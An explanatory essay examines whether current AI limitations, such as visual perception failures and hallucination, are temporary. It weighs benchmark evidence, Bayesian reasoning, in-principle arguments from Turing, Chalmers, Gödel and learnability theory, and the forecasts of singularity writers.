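# Forecasting future AI capabilities from limitations that are not yet overcome

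## What it means to call a limitation temporary

A limitation is something that an artificial intelligence (AI) system fails at. Engineers, investors and critics mostly agree about what today's systems get wrong, but disagree about whether those failures will last. Some call a given limitation temporary, meaning that they expect later systems to overcome it. Others see a permanent defect in the way developers build these systems, or in machines as such. Both views are forecasts, and the dispute is hardest to settle when nobody has yet shown a mechanism that would remove the failure, because those who expect a fix have no working example and those who don't can seldom prove that a fix is impossible.

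Most current general-purpose AI systems are built around a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns to predict text; newer versions also take in images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 such models on questions that people find easy. One question shows a picture of a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order. The answer is green, yellow, white, blue, blue. Models from several companies get it wrong, although the best models have reached gold-medal level at the world finals of a programming contest.

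The exam is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing systems. Its 544 prompts come in families of four, each with one seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The top five models got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single try, and all five reached 100% under a lenient rule that requires only one right answer in several tries. Under a strict rule that requires a right answer on every repeat and variant, they averaged 85.8%, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

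One reader of these figures concludes that the failure is disappearing. Google's launch announcement, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, reported "significant progress" by leading models over the previous six months. That gain is probably somewhat overstated, because Kelly and colleagues kept only seed questions that at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had answered incorrectly at least once in four tries. This selection biases the results against those five models, so a later model of equal ability would appear better than them.

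Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on the exam, and extra reasoning helped far less there than on text. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder visual test, with questions about things people take in at a glance, such as whether a car will fit through a gap. The best of 25 models scored 53.6%, while people scored 93.1%. A Russian news report, *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), attributed 94% of the models' errors to perception. It also relayed the conclusion of Scale, a company that helped build the test, that more reasoning cannot make up for architectural limits in the underlying vision. These results support the narrower conclusion that longer reasoning is not the remedy, but they do not show that the limits are architectural, because they do not test whether different training on images would help.

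### Terms on which the dispute turns

Scaling means improving models with more computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) while the method stays largely the same. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes whether scaling will be enough as arguably the central disagreement in the field. The report, which language models drafted and RAND Corporation researchers checked, contrasts a "continuation and sufficiency" position with a "plateau and insufficiency" position.

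Most such forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Sarma and colleagues use the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. A model that misreads neon signs might still meet this definition. It would have more trouble meeting another on their list, which requires the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult, including perception. So whether a limitation stands in the way of AGI can depend on which definition a forecaster uses.

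A model may score well on public questions because its training data included the questions and answers. Researchers call this contamination, and they guard against it with a held-out test, which uses cases that neither the system nor its developers have seen. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) describes how the organisers published most of a set of very hard academic questions and kept a private set to check whether models had overfitted to the public one. Kelly and colleagues released only about a fifth of their prompts.

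Low scores can also mislead, because they depend partly on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to get a model's best performance. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of learning in unfamiliar puzzle environments, when testers ran it in the benchmark's neutral software, and 99.9% in a specialised software layer that rival developers cannot use. A tester who had only the lower score could easily have attributed to the model a limitation that came partly from the set-up. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that results depend so much on the prompt and the examples that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do a task.

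### One model, one method, any machine

A limitation may belong to one model, to a method, or, some claim, to any machine. An earlier visual benchmark shows how to begin telling these apart. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* describes 388 tasks that draw on skills children acquire very young. Most models scored zero when they had to trace a line through crossings, but Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Preview scored 83.3%. Because a system of the same general kind had mostly succeeded, the failure was a limitation of particular models. When the task was to count blocks in a three-dimensional pile, the best model scored only 20.5%, while people scored 100%. A failure that every tested model shares may be a limitation of the method.

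A failure shared by many models is only a candidate for a lasting limitation. Developers train on similar data and borrow one another's techniques, so 25 models that fail together provide much less than 25 independent pieces of evidence. The case is stronger when someone traces the failure to a feature of the design. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) calls a failure "fundamental" when its source is intrinsic to LLM architectures and it appears across many tasks. One of its examples is that models give different answers when the same information comes in a different order. Causal masking, a rule in the standard architecture that lets each position in a text draw only on what precedes it, is part of the cause. But the paper also traces such biases to the training data and to the human raters whose feedback shapes a model, both of which developers can change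 without changing the architecture.

Tests on present systems are very weak evidence about all possible machines, since they sample only what engineers have built so far. A claim that no machine could ever do something needs an argument from what machines are. People just as often make the opposite mistake of treating success on one task as proof that a method can do others. When a new model handles a task that its predecessor failed, this refutes the claim that the method could not do that task, but not a claim about another task the method still fails, such as continual learning (acquiring lasting new skills after release).

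### Possible, how, and when

Someone who calls a limitation temporary is making a claim about whether anyone can remove it, how, and by when. Whether it can be removed may depend on the method. Sarma and colleagues report that Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, thinks LLMs that produce text one piece at a time cannot reach human-level intelligence, because they lack world models (internal representations of how things behave), sensory grounding and the capacity to plan. He has proposed a different design that learns from observation, and he wrote in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", with a chance of much longer. He therefore expects AI to overcome these limitations, but not through LLMs of this kind, so quoting him only as a sceptic or only as an optimist leaves out part of his forecast.

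A date for overcoming a limitation is only clear if we know what must have happened by then. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists in a laboratory, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably affects society. Two people can give dates decades apart and both be right because they mean different events. For a forecast to be capable of being proved wrong, the forecaster has to set the task, the standard of success and the deadline beforehand, as the parties did in a 2022 bet on whether image generators would learn to compose a scene.

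### How much support a mechanism has

An explanation of how a limitation could be overcome can have more or less support. One standard is a demonstrated mechanism, meaning that a way of removing the limitation is known and has worked on cases it was not built for. Support can fall short of that standard or exceed it by varying degrees.

| Degree of support | What there is to show |
|---|---|
| No proposal | Nobody has described a way of removing the limitation |
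| Existence proof elsewhere | Something else, such as the human brain, does what the system cannot |
| Proposed mechanism | Someone has described a way that might work, without results |
| Success on a small case | The remedy works in a simplified setting, or on cases its builders chose |
| Success on held-out cases at scale | The remedy works on many cases its builders had not seen |
| Success in ordinary use | The remedy keeps working for people who bring their own tasks and their own mess |

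A mechanism counts as demonstrated once it succeeds on held-out cases at scale. Multi-step reasoning in mathematics has met this standard. Bengio and colleagues recall that models abruptly got better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step, which was a success on a small case. Developers then trained models to write out intermediate steps unprompted. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems every year. By early 2026, "reasoning systems" of this type were mainstream products.

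The remedy has helped little, if at all, with the neon sign. According to the Russian report, answers on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* that averaged 4,000 tokens (word fragments) did not solve the problem and sometimes lowered accuracy, and cropping the images to imitate a focused gaze barely helped. A mechanism shown to work on one limitation is still only a proposal for the next. Human sight is excellent proof that this kind of visual perception is possible, but at least two of the several proposals for achieving it in AI have done badly in trials. There may be other proposals that outsiders can't see. Bengio and colleagues note that companies disclose little about how they develop their most advanced models, so the public can see a score rise without learning what raised it.

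### What counts as evidence

Whether a new result supports "temporary" depends on how much better that hypothesis predicted it than the rival did. Probability theory gives the rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a person gives the hypothesis before seeing the result, and the posterior odds are the odds they give it afterward. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the result if the rival hypothesis is true. A result that is equally probable under both hypotheses has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, however impressive it looks.

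When somebody publishes an embarrassing failure, the underlying weakness is "temporary" if developers will remove it within a few generations of models, and "deep" if it will stay even though they patch the examples that become famous. As an illustration, suppose a forecaster starts at even odds between the two, and the next model answers the published example correctly. If the forecaster gives this result a probability of 0.9 for a temporary weakness and 0.6 for a deep one, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. This result, which gets most of the publicity, therefore raises belief in "temporary" only from 50% to 60%.

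Suppose instead that the forecaster learns that the next model also solves unseen variants of the example. This result has a probability of 0.8 if the weakness is temporary and 0.1 if it is deep. The ratio is 8, which raises the forecaster's belief that the weakness is temporary from 50% to 89%. Multiplying 8 by the earlier 1.5 would be a mistake, because a model that solves the variants will nearly always solve the original too, so success on the original adds almost no further evidence.

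The same numbers can be applied to a patch, which lets a model solve the original problem but not its variants. If every model that solves the variants also solves the original, the chance of this result is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 under "temporary" and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 under "deep". The ratio is 0.2, so belief that the limitation is temporary falls to 17%. Song and colleagues describe an example from tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. GPT-3 largely failed these tests. Later models such as GPT-4o passed many of the standard versions, but small changes to the questions still disrupted their reasoning. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the example does not describe the newest systems.

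A loose deadline makes each test less informative. If "temporary" means "gone within thirty years", the chance that the very next model solves the variants might be 0.3 instead of 0.8. A failure on the variants would then lower belief that the limitation is temporary from 50% to only 44%, compared with 18% under the stricter meaning. A forecaster who allows more time risks less at each test, and so should claim less support when the forecast survives one. Similarly, Sarma and colleagues argue that because both camps in the scaling debate expect benchmark scores to keep rising, the informative observation is whether the gains extend to tasks that are really new.

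### Why the date suffers most

The formula also shows how much confidence a forecaster should lose when nobody knows how to overcome a limitation. Suppose the forecaster is 95% sure that some machine could overcome it (odds of 19 to 1). If no machine could, there is certain to be no known remedy today. If some machine could, there may well still be no known remedy, as was once true of every limitation that engineers have since removed. If the probability of that is 0.7, the ratio of the two probabilities is also 0.7, so the odds fall to 13.3 to 1 and confidence falls to 93%. The probability would be lower if capable people had searched hard for decades. At 0.2, confidence would fall to 79%.

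For a limitation to be gone in five years, it must be removable, someone must find a way to remove it in time, and engineers must then make that work in time. If a mechanism has already been demonstrated, only the engineering is in doubt, and a forecaster might give it a 70% chance. Without a demonstrated mechanism, the forecaster must also include the 93% chance that the limitation is removable and, say, a 50% chance that someone finds a way soon enough, which gives 0.93 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 33%. Lacking a mechanism therefore barely lowers the chance that the limitation is removable but roughly halves the chance that it will be gone in five years. These numbers too are illustrative, but the asymmetry does not depend on them.

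When a forecaster is unsure how long a limitation will last, it may end sooner than expected as well as later. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. The institute overestimated how long the limitation would last even though it had designed the test itself. Bengio and colleagues say that researchers cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge, and that applies as much to "not this year" as to "next year". The forecaster's initial 95% needs a different defence, because it relies on the human brain as an existence proof, and philosophers have long disputed whether a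 computer could do what a brain does.

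## Arguments that machines can, or cannot, in principle

Before the field of artificial intelligence had a name, people were already claiming that there were things no machine could ever do. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing grouped some of these claims under the heading "Arguments from Various Disabilities". In each argument, the critic grants that machines can do everything mentioned so far but claims that nobody will ever make one do X. Turing's examples of X include learning from experience, using words properly, making mistakes, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new.

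Critics rarely gave reasons for these claims, and Turing guessed that they were generalizing from the machines they had seen. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, nearly all of which serve one narrow purpose and are useless for a slightly different one, and concludes that machines must be like that. Turing thought the sample was far too small to support this conclusion. He compared the critics to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

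Turing argued that machines showed little diversity of behaviour because they had little storage. Until shortly before he wrote, storage for even a thousand digits had been very rare. He also answered Ada Lovelace, who had written in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, could not originate anything. Turing accepted that she had no evidence that it could. But the Engine was a universal machine, which means that with enough storage and speed and a suitable program it could mimic any other digital machine. If any digital machine can originate something, then the Engine could have done so too. This argument does not establish that any digital machine can.

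Turing's reply to his critics shows that the failures of familiar machines are weak evidence about all machines, but it leaves open whether any machine will ever do what those machines cannot. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer would often pass for a person in five minutes of typed conversation, but he offered this as a conjecture and did not derive it from his reply. His complaint about small samples also applies to optimists who have watched machines overcome a dozen limitations and infer that they will overcome the next. Those dozen cases may be the ones people remember because the machines succeeded.

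The reply has less force against the narrower claim that LLMs trained in the present way will go on failing at X. A critic can point to many models of exactly that kind. The sample is imperfect because the models resemble one another, but it represents such LLMs much better than typewriters and lathes represented all machines.

### The brain as an existence proof

Optimists usually go beyond Turing's reply by pointing to the human brain, a physical object that does the things critics say no machine can do. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives the argument in three premises:

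1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

He concludes that there will be AI within centuries unless "defeaters" prevent it. He defines AI as a system at least as intelligent as an average human. Defeaters are anything that stops intelligent beings from using a capacity they have, such as a disaster or a decision not to proceed. Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour.

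The first premise is that the brain is a machine, which Chalmers defines as something made of parts that obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Other organs seem to be machines in this sense, and he sees no reason to treat the brain as an exception. Few people will disagree unless they think that something non-physical steers the brain. However, the premise only gives us a physical system that can do what people do. The second premise has to show that a computer can do it too, and that part of the argument relies on three unproven steps.

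The argument that the brain is an existence proof for AI often assumes that computation can reproduce what the brain does. Chalmers relies on the claim that a computer can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as one likes. Turing considered the objection that the nervous system is continuous, so a small error in measuring a nerve impulse might make a large difference later. He answered that a questioner who saw only typed replies could not exploit the difference between a continuous system and a digital one. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain depends on quantum processes that no algorithm can capture. Chalmers replies that his argument does not require AI to be a computer, since engineers could build a device that uses the same quantum processes. This is a fair defence of his conclusion, but most people who use the existence proof are forecasting what software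 on ordinary chips will do. If Penrose were right, the brain would show that some artefact could overcome today's limitations, but it would not support their forecast.

Another unproved step is that the computation is feasible. A system can be possible to simulate "arbitrarily closely" and still require more computing power than anyone will ever have. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answers a critic who thinks the brain is too complex to emulate soon. He expects that by the end of this century people will be able to simulate individual cells and their connections very well. He allows a second century for the remaining structure of the brain, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admits that these "seat-of-the-pants estimates" are not science.

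The argument also assumes that people can find a method. Engineers could in theory emulate a brain by brute force without understanding how it produces intelligence, but the developers of LLMs are not copying brains. For them, the brain shows that a solution exists but not whether their own approach leads to it. Chalmers himself wrote in 2010 that the main bottleneck was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Although he fully accepted the brain as proof that human-level AI is possible, he said he would be surprised to see it within three decades and put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhere over one half.

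A second argument, from evolution, is meant to show that a method is within reach. Blind natural selection produced intelligence, so a deliberate search of a similar kind should be able to produce it again. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out a selection effect that weakens this argument. Even if intelligence evolves on only a tiny fraction of planets, everyone who considers the question lives on one of them, so our own existence is weak evidence about how hard intelligence is to find. Intelligence that evolved separately, as in octopuses, is better evidence because it isn't subject to this bias in the same way. Chalmers thinks the argument is worth taking seriously, but because of these doubts he relies on it less than on emulation.

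The third premise raises the question of whether an emulated brain would have a mind. John Searle argued that it need not, and so rejected what he called "strong AI", the thesis that a suitably programmed computer has a mind. Chalmers sets the objection aside by stipulating that intelligence is a matter of behaviour. This is reasonable when the question is whether a limitation will last. Counting the blocks in a pile correctly is a matter of behaviour, and Searle's argument gives no reason to expect that a system will fail at it.

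### Extendible methods

Chalmers next argues that AI will lead to "AI+", a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. He reasons that if there is AI, people will have produced it by an extendible method. If so, they will soon be able to extend the method, and doing so will yield AI+. Jesse Prinz (2013), a philosopher who finds the reasoning problematic, explains that an extendible method is one that can also create forms of intelligence beyond those of ordinary human brains.

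The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers answered that he needs only a small, finite extension, enough to get from AI to AI+. The choice of method is a more awkward problem. According to The New Atlantis, Chalmers does not count brain emulation as extendible and regards simulated evolution as the most plausible candidate. Improving an emulation only makes it a more faithful copy of the same brain. So although emulation has the best argument for reaching human level, simulated evolution has a better one for going further. The case for simulated evolution rests on an argument that Chalmers treated as secondary.

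Chalmers's premises do not support the similar argument some people make about scaling, that more of it will remove the remaining failures because it has already removed so many. Chalmers considers whether a method that has already produced human-level intelligence can go a little further, while the dispute over scaling is about whether it will reach that level at all. Treating scaling's early success as proof that it will get there is the first-step fallacy.

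### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

On the other side, some critics have tried to prove that machines have limits, rather than just infer them from the machines they have seen. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel offered an informal "demonstration" that good automatic translation was out of reach. The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in 1961, and later Penrose started from Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any consistent formal system strong enough to express basic arithmetic contains arithmetical statements that it can neither prove nor disprove.

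Lucas and Penrose take any machine M that proves statements of arithmetic and construct a statement, G, that is true if and only if M never proves it. If M proved G, then G would be false. So if M proves only truths, it never proves G, and G is therefore true. A person who follows this reasoning can see that G is true, although M cannot prove it. Since M could have been any machine, Lucas and Penrose conclude that the person is not a machine.

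*Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) lists three assumptions the argument requires. The first is that the person never endorses a false statement of the relevant kind, or is at least entitled to trust that M never proves one. The second is that the person can follow the reasoning from M's reliability to the truth of G. The third is that one fixed machine, rather than a series of increasingly strong ones, captures everything the person can do in mathematics.

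The standard reply to the first assumption is that human mathematicians make mistakes. The person has shown only that G is true *if* M is reliable, and a machine of ordinary strength can prove that conditional too. To do better than the machine, the person would have to know that M is reliable, which would be hard to know about a program complex enough to match a human mathematician. Turing had already written that critics asserted "without any sort of proof" that the human intellect is free of such limits, and that outdoing one machine does not mean outdoing every machine.

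Gödel's theorem applies to all computers, present and future, but the failure it guarantees is a very peculiar one, and nobody has shown that people are exempt from it. The theorem has no bearing on whether a computer can, for example, read a neon sign. Chalmers adds, in answer to the logician Selmer Bringsjord, that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same class of computing system. If they do, the class may also include systems far more intelligent than Einstein, and proving that a machine belongs to it tells us very little about how intelligent the machine can be.

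### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

Most critics of present systems make a weaker claim than Lucas did. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts their arguments by the alleged obstacle. A task might be impossible for any computer, possible only with an absurd amount of computation, or impossible to learn from a realistic amount of data. It might also exceed what a given kind of network can represent, or not be a computation at all. Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many of the arguments are really about learning. LeCun's complaint that LLMs lack world models is an example, because a large enough network could in principle represent a world model, but we don't know whether training on text would produce one.

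The most ambitious argument about learning comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They grant that human cognition is a form of computation, and therefore that a program that behaves like a person exists, but they deny that anybody could find one by learning from data in a feasible amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and of what people do in them. Her data contain no errors and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed limit, for which

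Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

In this formula, s is a situation drawn at random, A(s) is what the program does in it, Bₛ is the set of things a human might do in it, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. Random guessing would score |Bₛ|/|B|, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat guessing, where n is the length of the description of a situation. This margin may shrink as n increases, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n. Ingenia needs only a non-negligible chance of success.

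Van Rooij and colleagues argue that even this is intractable, meaning that the resources required become astronomical for situations of realistic complexity. Their proof uses an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives samples from some source, each consisting of a string of bits and a one-bit label. The solver is also guaranteed that either a short, efficient program predicts the label perfectly or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that deciding which of these holds is intractable. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, the solver could run it on the samples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beat chance, a perfect predictor would have to exist. Ingenia's method would thus solve a problem that has no fast solution, so she cannot have such a method.

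"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" concludes that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, and calls existing systems decoys. The result depends on conjectures about computational difficulty that most specialists believe but nobody has proved, though few people would reject the argument for relying on them.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a more serious problem. Van Rooij and colleagues describe Ingenia's data as examples of human behaviour, but their proof requires her method to work on whatever data Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, which might come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. One such source could be a cryptographic function designed so that its output has no usable pattern. Human behaviour, by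 contrast, is full of structure, since a person playing chess, for instance, nearly always makes a legal move. A method could learn human behaviour very well and fail on the cryptographic function, and then the proof would not hold. Van Rooij and colleagues proved that no feasible method can learn from every source that can be sampled efficiently, and computer scientists have known roughly the same result since the 1980s.

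Guerzhoy checks this by substitution. The proof uses no facts about people, so we can replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a large image collection, without weakening any step. The proof would then show that learning to label those photographs is intractable, although neural networks learned to do it well in 2012. It would also show that no machine can feasibly learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

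Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof without showing that human behaviour is learnable, as he acknowledges. Repairing the proof would require a precise mathematical description of human behaviour. It would also have to account for inductive biases, the built-in preferences for certain patterns that let a learner succeed on structured data where a blind search would fail. In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from natural history. If no physical process can feasibly produce a creature with human language, then either the conjectures about difficulty are wrong or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He thinks doubting the conjectures is clearly more reasonable. But wherever the unlikely event happened, the creatures it produced would be there to find it surprising, so this argument is open to the same reply as Chalmers's argument from evolution.

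If the proof worked, it would establish a limitation of one very broad method, learning from examples of behaviour, but not of other ways to build a mind. As it stands, it rules out only a universal learner, which nobody needs. Even a repaired version would be about resemblance to people, and a system can surpass people at a task without resembling them. Van Rooij and colleagues extend their conclusion to particular capacities such as language, reasoning and perception, and predict that rigorous tests will always expose a difference between AI and people. But they also say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough. If every human-like result can be dismissed this way, an AI's failures on such tests are only weak evidence for their claim.

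### Must language models hallucinate?

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model presents as fact. Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli argued in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) that no language model can avoid hallucinating entirely. They define hallucination as any disagreement between a model's output and the correct output, and use a method of proof related to Gödel's. Given a numbered list of all the models that some procedure could generate, one can define a set of correct answers so that every model gets at least one wrong. The correct answer to the first question differs from the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question differs from the second model's, and so on.

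This theorem, like Gödel's, applies to every machine of the kind it describes, whatever its design or training. It also has the same weakness, because the correct answers are constructed so that the models get them wrong. It cannot be used to estimate how often a model will be wrong about medicine or railway timetables, and it would apply equally to a person whose answers followed a computable rule.

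Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) covers a narrower class of systems and gives a rate of hallucination. A calibrated model's probabilities match the frequencies of what it predicts, and the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, tends to produce such models. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it has not learned. Kalai and Vempala showed that a calibrated model will hallucinate about facts of this kind at a rate close to the proportion of them that appeared exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appeared only once, we should expect the model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

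Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Vempala and Edwin Zhang extended this work in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and explained that a system can escape the result by declining to answer. They describe a program that uses a stored list of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, and the earlier theorem does not apply to it because it is not designed to match the distribution of ordinary text. The limitation therefore applies to models that have completed only the first stage of training, and later training could in principle remove it.

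They blame the persistence of hallucination partly on benchmarks. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a model that always guesses will outscore one that is honest about what it doesn't know. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. For a model that is right with probability p, the expected score from answering is

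p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs three points. A model that is 60% sure can expect to lose 0.6 points by answering, and does better to abstain. Under ordinary grading t is zero, so even a 1% chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile.

A system that always abstains by saying "I don't know" is truthful but useless. Turing noted in 1950 that for any given machine there are some questions it will either answer wrongly or never answer. The theorems guarantee that some questions will go without a correct answer, but developers can still choose abstention over error. Nobody has yet shown that this works in a useful general assistant, which would have to recognise when it doesn't know the answer to questions its developers have not seen, and still answer most of what people ask.

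### What a bare possibility licenses

None of these theorems shows that a computer cannot do what people do, and the brain is good reason to think that some machine can. But a capability that is possible in principle might arrive next year or in three hundred years, and either date is compatible with every premise Chalmers defends.

A possibility might justify precaution even if it can't justify a forecast. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early on thin evidence may impose rules that prove useless or harmful, but if it waits for good evidence, AI may cause harm first. The dilemma is worse when capabilities appear quickly. For example, a government that relied on the AI Security Institute's forecast about its simulated network would have had no time to prepare for GPT-6.2 Astra.

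Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) partly support earlier action in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested. They argue that the science of AI is too immature for policymakers to rely only on harms that have already occurred, and that evidence should also come from modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical comparison. They recommend policies that produce better evidence, such as a system for reporting harmful incidents and protection for outside researchers who test models.

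The trouble with precaution is that it can let any capability somebody can imagine make demands on policy. A measure is worth its cost if

p × e × L > C

where p is the probability that the dangerous capability arrives, e is the fraction of the harm that the measure would prevent, L is the size of the harm and C is the cost of the measure. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the harm would be $100 billion and the measure would prevent a tenth of it. If the capability has a 1% chance of arriving, the measure is worth up to $100 million. If the chance is one in a million, it is worth $10,000. An argument that the capability is possible in principle cannot tell us which of these figures to use, because it shows only that p is not zero. And if advocates may also make L as large as they like, they can justify any expense at all. Their opponents can play the same game by imagining an AI that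 cures a terrible disease, which precaution would delay.

Chalmers argues that if there is even a 1% chance of explosive growth in machine intelligence within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it now. That is so few people that the conclusion would hold even if the 1% were much too high. Incident reporting and testing models for dangerous skills also take little enough effort to be justified at a low probability, and they help replace a guessed value of p with a better estimate. A ban on a whole line of research is a far greater sacrifice, so those who want one need evidence that the capability is likely to arrive, such as a mechanism that has already worked on a small case or a trend that has held up.

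## How strong-AI and transhumanist writers explain present shortfalls

The most confident forecasts that AI's limitations are temporary come from writers who expect machines to match and then far surpass people. Some call this prospect "strong AI", by which they mean machine intelligence at or above the human level, not Searle's thesis about minds. Several are also transhumanists, who believe technology can and should take people beyond their present biological limits. These writers seldom deny that today's machines fall short, but they think the shortfall is weak evidence about what future machines will be able to do.

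The British mathematician I. J. Good set the pattern in 1965, in a passage quoted in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024). He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularised the name "singularity" for such an event, wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later supplied timetables, trends and a formula.

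These writers and their successors explain present failures in six ways. They call a failure an engineering detail, or they expect an exponential trend, a method nobody has yet specified, or improving AI to overcome it. When a forecast runs late, they may move the date or redefine the goal. Each move is sometimes reasonable, but each can also make a forecast impossible to refute with any evidence.

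### An engineering detail

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, on why machines did not understand documents as people do. He said that the brain has trillions of connections and the largest networks had only billions, but "I'm sure the hardware people will fix that". Mitchell, a computer scientist, offered this as an example of misplaced confidence. Hinton's confidence looks more justified now, since developers have trained networks with more than a trillion parameters and LLMs handle documents far better than their predecessors did. But hardware explains only part of this progress, because developers also changed the design and training of the networks.

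Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more detailed argument of this type in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought simple obstacles were "hobbling" models by keeping them from using abilities they already had. He wanted developers to let models think for longer, use a computer, and absorb the background a new employee picks up in the first weeks of a job. He expected this "unhobbling", together with more computation, to produce something like a remote worker by 2027. Three months after publication, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length. Models that operate computers soon followed, but learning on the job has proved harder to achieve.

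If a model is merely hobbled, better prompts, tools or modest extra training should let it use an ability it already has. The claim that a model is hobbled loses support when testers try a good range of these remedies and scores on held-out cases barely change, as happened when longer reasoning and cropped images failed to help models with *Humanity's Sixth Sense*. The claim is reasonable when the same model succeeds in a different set-up, or when the proposed remedy has already worked on a similar failure.

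### An exponential trend

Moravec thought AI had lagged mainly because computers were so much weaker than brains. In *Mind Children* (1988) he estimated that ten trillion operations per second would match a human brain, and that personal computers would be that fast by about 2030. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil generalized from the growth of computing to a law that progress in information technology feeds on itself, so its power for a given price grows exponentially. He argued that people misjudge the future because they expect it to resemble the present.

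The appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), derives the law from two assumptions. Let V be the speed of computation and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Then

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. More knowledge gives faster computers, and faster computers add to knowledge more quickly. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, and the solution is exponential growth:

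W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

Kurzweil reported that his data showed even faster growth, because the rate of exponential growth was itself rising exponentially.

The derivation depends on c₂ staying constant, so that an hour of computing adds as much knowledge late in the process as it did at the start. If ideas become harder to find, c₂ will fall. If it fell in proportion to 1/W, for instance, dW/dt would be constant and knowledge would grow linearly. The equations assume that returns don't diminish, so support for that assumption has to come from history.

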